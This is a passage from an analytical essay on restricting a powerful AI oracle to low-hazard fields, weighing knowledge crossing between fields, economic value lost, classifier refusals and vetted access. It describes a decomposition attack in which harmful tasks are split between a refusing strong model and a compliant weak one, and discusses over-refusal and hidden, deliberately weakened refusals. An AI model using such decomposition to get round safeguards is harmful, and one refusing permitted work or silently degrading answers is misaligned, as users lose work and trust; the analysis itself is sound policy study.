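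Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they tested only models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and warn that the trend could reverse. A larger model may learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material that a user or a search tool supplies. A filter that works on today's small models may therefore fail on a much more capable one, perhaps without any sign of trouble at the sizes researchers can afford to test.

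They still think filtering would be worth doing in that case. A model that has not learned virology must reason at length to answer a dangerous question that it could otherwise have answered from memory. If the operators can read that reasoning, they have many more chances to notice what the model is doing and stop it. The protection depends on whether the operators, or a program they trust, can follow the reasoning of a system far more capable than any human expert.

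## How knowledge crosses from one field to another

An oracle trained without virology might never work out the missing science, but a virologist could still use its answers about protein folding. Because the restriction doesn't apply to the oracle's readers, its effect depends on how often people carry results into the excluded fields, how long that takes, and whether the results do more good or harm there. Researchers have measured the spread of useful knowledge between fields, but the evidence on harmful knowledge is mostly history and argument.

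### Citation steps from papers to patents

In a 2017 study in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. They counted the citations separating each paper from the nearest patent. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. A paper cited by a distance-1 paper but by no patent is at distance 2, and so on. Clancy's *How useful is science* describes the same count starting from patents. A patent that cites a paper is at distance 1, and a patent that cites no science but builds on a distance-1 patent is at distance 2.

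Suppose a paper on delivery routes cites a theorem about networks, a paper on warehouse robots cites the delivery paper, and a patent cites the robot paper. The theorem is then three citations away from the patent.

Among papers cited at least once, 80 per cent were linked to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents were linked back to a paper. The chains were usually two to four steps long. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents, and nanotechnology and computer science were among the closest. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern's business school, quotes one of the two researchers as saying that the interaction between science and invention was much more widespread than expected.

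The longer citation chains are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. If every paper cites 30 others, a patent that cites a single paper is linked to 30 more at distance 2, up to 900 at distance 3 and up to 27,000 at distance 4. Most of those 27,000 probably contributed nothing to the invention. Patent citations also leave out much of what the inventor had learned, because they mainly serve to mark the legal limits of the inventor's claim.

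Short chains do seem to matter. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) used the same distance and found that patents close to science are worth more to their owners than others in the same technology. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, 2019) found that, across disciplines, patents are also far more likely to cite the papers that scientists cite most. The average distance for mathematics comes mostly from ordinary papers, so it probably overstates how far an oracle's best theorems would be from use. But Poege measured quality by how often other scientists cite a paper, and they are unlikely to cite a proof that none of them can follow.

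### Patents in neighbouring technologies

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, studied how inventions in one technology lead to inventions in others. They took 1.8 million US patents, sorted them into 36 technologies, and used older citations to work out how much each technology drew on every other. They then predicted the number of patents in technology j in year t as

P̂_j(t) = Σ_k Σ_a c_jk(a) × P_k(t − a),

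where P_k(t − a) is the number of patents in another technology k filed a years earlier, and c_jk(a) is the rate at which patents in j had cited patents in k that were a years old. The sum covers delays of one to ten years.

The predictions explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting between 1995 and 2004. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because a large technology tends to stay large regardless of what happens in neighbouring ones. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each technology, the predictions explained 14 per cent, and a 10 per cent rise in predicted patents went with a rise of about 8.5 per cent in actual patents. When they used 353 narrower classes of technology, the rise in actual patents was 3 to 4 per cent.

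For example, inventors patented at similar rates in coatings and in nuclear and X-ray technology from 1975 to 1984. X-ray inventors drew about a quarter of their outside knowledge from electrical measurement, and coatings inventors drew about as much from a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next ten years, patenting grew much faster in those chemicals than in electrical measurement. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

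Most knowledge is used in or near the field that produced it. When Acemoglu and colleagues grouped patented technologies into six broad categories, 81 per cent of the citations a patent received one year after its invention came from its own category, and 75 per cent did after ten years. Each technology also depended mainly on about ten others. This pattern was stable, with a correlation above 0.9 from one decade to the next.

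An operator could therefore use such a map to predict ordinary crossings from a permitted field, such as the one from organic chemistry to drugs, which will probably continue. But an unusual crossing can do the most damage, and such a map would not have predicted that Kani's theorem would be used to break the cipher SIKE.

Patents are also a poor guide to harm, because criminals don't file them, governments keep weapons research secret, and nobody can patent a theorem as such. The figure of a quarter describes where citations came from. It doesn't estimate how much benefit would cross from an oracle's permitted fields, because a single citation may represent a great invention or a trivial one.

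### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, discovered a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by reading published papers. In Raynaud's, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. One set of papers reported that patients often have thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clump easily. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump, and helps blood vessels relax. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had published the suggestion that fish oil might treat Raynaud's.

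A later trial gave Swanson some support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without either group knowing which. The fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another illness. Swanson had used the method again in 1988 and found eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency.

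Someone who had read everything would find many more. Among n topics there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. A specialist who knows 20 topics well can compare 190 pairs. A system that knows 10,000 topics can compare about 50 million. If only one pair in 100,000 held a useful link that people had missed (an invented figure), that would still come to 500 discoveries, none of which would require a new experiment to suggest it.

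Confirming the leads would take longer than finding them. If the system mistook one in a thousand worthless pairs for a promising one, it would produce about 50,000 false leads along with the 500 good ones. A superintelligent system should make fewer such mistakes, since it could reason about how fish oil acts on blood vessels instead of matching words. It would still need a trial whenever the published facts did not settle the question.

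AI systems have begun to do this kind of work. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, reported that a group of AI agents called Robin had searched the literature and proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness in old age. Experiments on cells supported the idea, but they do not show that the drug helps patients.

A field-restricted oracle could not make such a link if one half lay in a subject it had never studied, but it could supply the other half. If it explained how some molecule changes the shape of a protein, a reader who knew the medical literature or a general-purpose model could make the link. The same applies to two harmless-looking papers that together explain how to do something terrible. Pointing out such a pair would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

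### Nielsen's case against harmless understanding

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone can have the benefits of science without its dangers. His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped lead to semiconductors, modern materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. The physicists of the 1920s could not have kept the benefits and declined the weapons, because both came from the same understanding of atoms.

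In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". For example, doctors who want to use a virus to deliver a gene need to control how well it evades the immune system, how far it spreads and how often it kills. Someone who has learned to turn these properties down can very often turn them up. On this view, a list of low-hazard sciences is a list of sciences that people do not yet understand deeply.

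He adds that the experts may not foresee the danger. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Separate findings that are only mildly worrying can also combine into something much worse, so checking answers one at a time would not be enough.

The argument depends on the idea that understanding something lets people control it, which isn't always true. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but can't move the Moon. Forecasters have become much better at predicting a hurricane's path, but nobody can steer one. Nielsen's examples come from fields where people can manipulate what they study. Even in those fields, we can't tell from the shared origin of benefits and harms how much of each will follow, or how soon.

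### From understanding to a weapon

The best reply, according to Nielsen himself, is that even if an AI can describe a terrible virus, governments can control the machines that make DNA, check orders for dangerous sequences and send in the police. Turning general understanding into a usable weapon takes many more steps, and people can guard them.

The history of the atomic bomb supports this reply better than it supports Nielsen. Physicists had the main theory of quantum mechanics by 1926, but chemists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. The United States then spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people to build the first bombs. Roughly nine-tenths of the money went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they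 produced a credible design in about three years. So a small group could acquire the knowledge, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Nielsen agrees that the main obstacle is getting the fissile material, which governments have controlled fairly well.

He answers that this way of coping works only if dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. He suggests that a superintelligent AI might uncover new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while lawmakers and inspectors would work at their usual speed. These figures are guesses, unsupported by measurement. The worry about speed is still reasonable, because defenders often need many people to agree before they can act, while an attacker may need only a few.

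Fissile material is also unusually easy to guard. It is rare, and making it takes a large plant that is hard to hide. DNA is much easier to make, though the companies that sell it can screen orders. A method for breaking a cipher needs no special material, and anyone who has it can send it across the world in a second. The reply to Nielsen is therefore strong for bombs, weaker for proteins and almost useless for codebreaking, where the only remaining defense is to replace the cipher.

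People deal with fire in a similar way, as Nielsen points out. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and alarms, instead of making matches safe.

### The account with crossing included

The basic account of benefit and harm assumed that nothing crosses. To correct it, let q be the share of the excluded fields' benefit B that people obtain anyway by using permitted answers, and p the share of the harm H that happens anyway. A restricted oracle is then worth A + qB − pH. Subtracting the value of an unrestricted one, A + B − H, gives

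gain from restriction = (1 − p)H − (1 − q)B.

The first term is the harm avoided, and the second is the benefit lost. The table uses the same invented values as before, B = 60 and H = 80, and the shares p and q are also invented.

| Harm that crosses | Benefit that crosses | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
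| 70% | 40% | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| 20% | 50% | 64 | 30 | 34 |

If half the harm and half the benefit cross, the restriction does half as much good but is still worth having. Equal shares never turn a good restriction into a bad one, though its effect shrinks to nothing as both approach 100 per cent. If a larger share of the harm crosses than of the benefit, the restriction can lose more benefit than the harm it prevents. For example, when 70 per cent of the harm crosses and only 40 per cent of the benefit, the operator gives up 36 units of benefit to avoid 24 of harm. When half the benefit crosses but only 20 per cent of the harm, the restriction is worth more than it would be if nothing crossed.

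If half the benefit crosses from one field to another, the restriction is no longer worthwhile once more than 62.5 per cent of the harm crosses too. Nobody can measure either share that precisely, so it is more useful to ask which is likely to be larger.

Beneficial uses of knowledge have some general advantages over harmful ones. Far more people want to cure diseases than to spread them. People seeking cures publish, attend each other's conferences and build openly on one another's patents, which helps good results reach other fields. People who mean harm have to work in secret and may need guarded materials.

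Other considerations support the opposite conclusion. An attacker needs only one route, can choose the easiest, and skips clinical trials. A useful drug has to pass those trials, and developing it requires answers about the disease, the dose and the side effects. If disease biology is among the excluded fields, a permitted answer about a protein supplies only the first piece of what is needed.

Which group of considerations matters more probably depends on what obstacles an attacker would still face after getting the answer. Where the attacker still needs rare materials or a well-equipped laboratory, the pattern is likely to resemble the last row of the table. This is true of climate modelling, and it may be true of protein structures as long as DNA companies keep checking orders.

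Codebreaking looks more like the third row. A theorem in geometry or number theory can become an attack without any laboratory work. The benefits of letting an oracle study ciphers, such as finding flaws in new schemes before anyone adopts them, depend on someone deliberately examining those schemes. An oracle barred from the subject would not do this, but an attacker would, using the oracle's theorems. This judgement rests on a few cases, and the patent data cannot test it.

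### How AI could shorten the delay

Knowledge has usually crossed between fields slowly because somebody in the second field has to hear of the result, recognise it in unfamiliar language and see what it is good for. Twenty-five years passed between Kani's theorem and the attack on SIKE, although for most of that time SIKE did not exist. A superintelligent oracle could cut the first two steps without leaving its permitted field. It could state a theorem in its most general form, list every kind of object the theorem covers and give a fast method for computing with it. Each of these would answer a mathematician's question well and also save a codebreaker months of work.

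Users could shorten the delay further with other AI systems. A general-purpose model might be far weaker than the oracle but trained on material about ciphers, viruses and drugs. It could break a forbidden problem into pieces that look like ordinary mathematics, send those to the oracle and combine the replies. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested a version of this in 2024. They gave the hard but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refused harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that did not. The pair produced hacking scripts and insecure code much more often than either model did alone.

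That experiment used models far below superintelligence, and a human or a weak model had to work out how to divide the task. Some tasks may be harder to divide. But the general-purpose models of 2026 are already good at applying other people's results, as Claude Mythos Preview did in its attack on HAWK.

Delay may be most of what a restriction provides. Suppose the 60 units of benefit and 80 of harm would arrive evenly over ten years, at 6 and 8 a year, and that all the knowledge eventually crosses between fields. If crossing takes four years, the restriction avoids 32 units of harm and loses 24 of benefit, a net gain of 8. If AI cuts the delay to one year, the gain falls to 2. If attackers need one year but doctors still need four, the restriction avoids only 8 units of harm and loses 24 of benefit, a net loss of 16.

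These sums assume that nothing else changes during the years of delay. If a hospital spends four years replacing RSA, an attack in the fifth year does much less damage, and the restriction has done more good than the sums show. But if the hospital puts off the work because the oracle is not allowed to discuss ciphers, it will be no better prepared when the attack comes.

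## How much value the restriction keeps and gives up

A restricted oracle could save many lives and still leave out most of what people hope to gain from advanced AI, because few of those gains depend mainly on mathematics, climate modelling or protein structure.

### Where people expect the gains

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known hopeful forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024. He expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results Amodei hopes for include ways to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and an end to most cancers. Amodei also expects AI to greatly reduce poverty and greatly improve mental health, government and work.

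An oracle confined to the permitted fields could do little about poverty or government, and Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't apply to it either. Infectious disease is one of the first subjects that a list of low-hazard sciences would exclude. Amodei also stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs the people or robots who carry them out, and invents laboratory methods, not a tool for analysing data. A protein oracle that refused questions about disease and laboratory work would be much closer to such a tool than to a virtual biologist.

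Even a small part of these gains would be worth a great deal. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimated that a 1 per cent reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion (quoted in Econlib, 2005). These figures measure what people gain from living longer, which is much more than they would earn in that time. If a protein oracle led to drugs that prevented 2 per cent of cancer deaths (a guess), it would be worth about $1 trillion on this measure.

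That gain would hardly show in economic growth, since many of the people saved would already be retired. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health may matter more than anything AI does for growth. Judging the oracle by growth alone would therefore undervalue its work on proteins.

Growth is still the usual test of whether a technology is transformative, and research contributes less to it than many people assume. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that US output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management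 and practice on the job. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work rather than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research.

Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI that automated all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. A field-restricted oracle would automate much less. Suppose the permitted fields supply a tenth of research's contribution to growth (an invented share), or 0.04 points a year. If the oracle made that contribution ten times larger, growth would rise from 1.9 per cent to about 2.3. Research may matter more than Erdil and Barnett think, since their method could miss some of its indirect effects. But even if research produced all 0.8 points of the growth that economists can't attribute to extra labour or equipment, the same calculation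 would give only about 2.6 per cent.

That is far below any reasonable threshold for a transformation. Benjamin Jones, one of the two economists who counted citations between papers and patents, puts a number on Karnofsky's definition in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The industrial revolution made growth ten to twenty times faster than before 1700, so he calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. Output per hour in the United States would then grow about 19 per cent a year.

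### Why one fast step is not enough

A new drug takes ten years to develop, and three of those years go on work that the oracle could do (the numbers are invented). If the oracle did that work instantly, the other seven years would remain, and drugs would arrive 10/7, or 1.43, times as fast. More generally, if the permitted fields account for a share s of the necessary work and the rest continues at its old pace, even infinite speed in those fields multiplies the total by at most

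1 / (1 − s).

The speed-up is at most 1.11 times when the oracle does a tenth of the work (s = 0.1) and 2.5 times when it does six-tenths (s = 0.6). A tenfold speed-up would require the oracle to do at least nine-tenths of the work.

Economists have found the same pattern in whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Machines made farming so productive that its share of the economy has shrunk towards zero, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output. The same could happen to proofs. Once an oracle could produce them with very little effort, nearly all the work of using mathematics would be in the steps the oracle could not do.

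The simple formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody can trade one for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more general version for the economy,

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is now a share of costs. The number σ measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and infinite speed in one kind of work gains nothing. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears. At σ = 1/2 the result is the simple formula, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for most of their estimates, which gives a lower limit.

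In Benjamin Jones's model of a research laboratory, managers can move the money they save on automated steps into the slower ones. At σ = 1/2, moving the money squares the gain.

| Share s that the oracle does | Limit with σ = 0.3 | Limit with σ = 1/2 | Limit with σ = 1/2 and savings spent on slower steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

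The last column is probably too generous for medicine, because extra money often can't speed up the research. For example, hiring more doctors doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

The share s also differs greatly between fields. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. The oracle would therefore be fastest in mathematics, the permitted field whose results usually have to pass through the most other people before anyone can use them. It might easily meet the tenfold standard within mathematics, and the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026 make that easier to believe. But the mathematics may be only a hundredth of the work of developing a new aircraft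 or medicine.

The history of computing gives some support to this pessimism. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2 per cent if σ is 1/2. An oracle that proved programs correct would improve only part of that sector, though it could also prevent expensive failures elsewhere, which the calculation leaves out.

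### Results that remove a bottleneck

These limits hold only if the slow steps stay slow whatever the oracle discovers. Amodei expects experiments, missing data and regulation to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, usually by giving researchers a new way to measure or alter living things.

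An enzyme used to copy DNA shows how this can happen. In the 1980s biologists learned to copy DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it, but the heat destroyed the enzyme that did the copying, so they had to add more in every cycle. A heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium made this unnecessary and let a machine do the whole job. Making proteins more stable is a task that a protein oracle could do well. One such answer could speed up work in almost every biology laboratory, including any that works on weapons.

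Clinical trials might also become shorter. Amodei argues that many are slow because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 / d²,

where d is the size of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs about a quarter as many patients. If a better molecule from the oracle halved the seven remaining years in the example above, drugs would arrive 2.9 times as fast instead of 1.43. The argument doesn't help with drugs that act on the wrong target. Amodei himself still expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, and he doubts that anyone could make a century of biological progress in one year.

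His argument also assumes an AI that is allowed to work on whatever is causing the delay. Much of the wider dispute about AI and growth is about that kind of AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case that Charles Jones considers, because its author expects automation to come sooner. Even if that forecast is right, we could infer little from it about an oracle whose owners forbid it to work on the slow steps, which other AI systems would have to work on instead.

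Jones and Tonetti provide some evidence of how much value a fixed list might give up. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, about 87 per cent of the growth in efficiency up to 2023 would have been lost. With a lower value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the loss falls to 57 per cent. The paper is a preliminary draft that relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly firms automated their work. Even so, most of the gains seem to have come from using machines for more kinds of work, and a permanent list of permitted fields would prevent that expansion. In the same model, infinitely fast machines that did 95 per cent of all tasks would raise output only about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining tasks.

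### What refusals cost now

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocking biology also let it offer the model to people in other fields without waiting for a better filter. This is the closest case so far of a company restricting a leading model by field.

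Small automated classifiers check each question, and a weaker model answers the ones they block. In August Anthropic changed the classifiers, and the number of blocked biology questions fell by about 85 per cent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The stronger model could then answer far more questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

A blocked user lost only the difference between the two models' answers. Someone trying to understand a blood test may have lost nothing, while a scientist with a hard research problem may have lost a lot. The 85 per cent is a share of questions, so it doesn't measure how much useful research the original block prevented. Each refusal by a superintelligent oracle would lose more value, because no weaker system could answer nearly as well.

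Wrong refusals are hard to avoid when dangerous questions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless questions to stop about ten dangerous ones. A filter can therefore look very accurate even though most of the people it refuses are innocent. An operator might accept that if one of the ten could start a pandemic, but would be foolish to if the worst result were a spoiled experiment.

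Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions. A better classifier therefore won't remove the whole problem. Blocking the whole field stops the person seeking a weapon more reliably, but it also shuts out all the legitimate scientists.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, at first without telling users when the limit applied. After complaints, it made these refusals visible and admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit, which was that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests.

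Hidden limits would be a serious problem in an oracle. Scientists would have no better source against which to check many of its answers, so one who received a deliberately weakened answer might take it for the best that science could do and abandon a promising idea. After an open refusal, the scientist would at least know to look elsewhere.

### Giving trusted users more access

An operator can recover some of the lost value by letting vetted people ask about excluded fields. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes such an arrangement for computer security. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but not the same safeguards. Anthropic expects companies that defend networks or run critical infrastructure to use it, but they must first join a programme called Project Glasswing.

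With the benefit and harm figures used throughout, B = 60 and H = 80, vetted access can be better than closing the field to everyone or opening it to everyone. Suppose vetted users would produce half of the excluded benefit, or 30 units, but only a twentieth of the harm, or 4 units. Letting them in adds 26 units to the value of the restricted oracle, while opening the field to everyone would subtract 20. With these figures, vetted access is worthwhile as long as the vetted users' share of the benefit is more than a third larger than their share of the harm.

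Vetting can fail, and a failure could do great harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against biological weapons. He would have passed almost any check of his qualifications. Someone could also steal a trusted user's login. An operator can reduce these risks by keeping records, limiting the number of questions and requiring two people to approve the most sensitive ones.

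How much of the benefit vetting recovers also depends on who can pass. Large companies and famous universities can fill in forms and pay for secure computers more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country, which may be the only one studying a local disease. People have also made important discoveries in fields where they had no credentials. Swanson, who connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, was an information scientist and might not have qualified for access to a medical oracle.

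### When rivals do not restrict

One developer's restriction does less good if someone else offers an equally capable oracle without it. An attacker needs only one unrestricted system and will look for it. Legitimate users can switch too, so the world doesn't necessarily lose all the benefit of the blocked research. But a hospital may have rules against using an unapproved system, and a drug company may not trust the other oracle's developer with its secrets. Attackers may therefore get around the restriction more easily than some legitimate users.

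Much depends on how long the restricted developer stays ahead. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download and alter, were on average about three months behind the leading closed ones. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap could be very different for a superintelligent oracle, especially if building one takes enormous computing power.

Suppose an open model catches up after three months, and that the excluded fields would produce 6 units of benefit and 8 of harm a year, as before. Attackers then switch to the open model, so the restriction avoids only 2 units of harm. If all the legitimate users switch just as quickly, the restriction gives up 1.5 units of benefit and is still slightly worthwhile. But if half of the benefit stays lost for the rest of a ten-year restriction, the loss rises to about 31 units, and the restriction still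 avoids only 2 units of harm.

The developer also loses customers, which gives its owners a reason to lift the restriction even while it is still doing good. A rule that applied to every developer would weaken that incentive, but it would have to cover open models, which users can retrain to remove refusals. Dalrymple estimates that rivals might accept heavy limits in return for more than 5 per cent of AI's potential value, but this assumes that they can agree on such a rule. Without an agreement, the best argument for restricting only the leading oracle is that even a short lead gives defenders some time, though this argument holds only if they use that time.

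### Opening fields in stages

A temporary restriction gives up much less value than a permanent one. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a common choice, delaying a cancer cure worth $50 trillion by ten years loses about $13 trillion of its value, compared with all $50 trillion if the cure never comes. The $13 trillion represents lives lost during the delay, since about 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year and a later cure would not help them.

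The harm from opening a field can fall as defences improve. Suppose a field would again bring 6 units of benefit a year, but its harm starts at 8 units a year and falls by a tenth each year as people replace old ciphers or screen more DNA orders. In the fourth year the harm drops to 5.8 units, below the benefit.

| Policy | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain compared with opening at once |
|---|---|---|---|
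| Open after three years | 21.7 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Open after ten years | 52.1 | 60 | −7.9 |

The same restriction is therefore worth having for three years but not for ten. If attackers improve faster than defenders, the harm grows and the field should stay closed. Nobody can measure these rates directly, so an operator would have to review the evidence about once a year.

Beginning with a short list of permitted fields makes sense because an operator can add a field at any time but can't take back an answer that has shown people how to break a cipher or make a virus. Another reason comes from Charles Jones, who argues that bottlenecks slow down the benefits of AI, because a useful product needs every step to work, but may speed up the harms, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link. If an excluded field had been open, its first years might therefore have produced few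 finished cures but several usable attacks.

Fable 5 went through a quick version of this process, from an almost complete block on biology in June to a much narrower one in August. The change came from better classifiers, and the world's defences against biological weapons are unlikely to have improved much in two months. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the company chose the right moment. An owner who responds to the most visible evidence will tend to open fields too early, because thousands of users complain when a model wrongly refuses a question and nobody reports an attack that a refusal prevented.

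Setting the conditions in advance would help with this. An operator could promise to open number theory once banks and governments have replaced the ciphers that depend on it, and protein design once DNA suppliers and the makers of laboratory DNA machines can reliably detect dangerous new sequences. Conditions are better than dates because a date can pass before the work is done. But hospitals that are slow to replace their ciphers could keep mathematicians waiting for decades, so the operator would also need to review conditions that nobody is close to meeting.

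An operator could give defenders access before anyone else. The designers of a new cipher or the companies that screen DNA could ask the oracle about weaknesses in their own systems and repair them, so that other researchers could use the field sooner. This would not work for a danger that nobody knows how to defend against, such as a new pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The operator might have to permanently block questions about designing such a pathogen, even if that hindered vaccine research somewhat.
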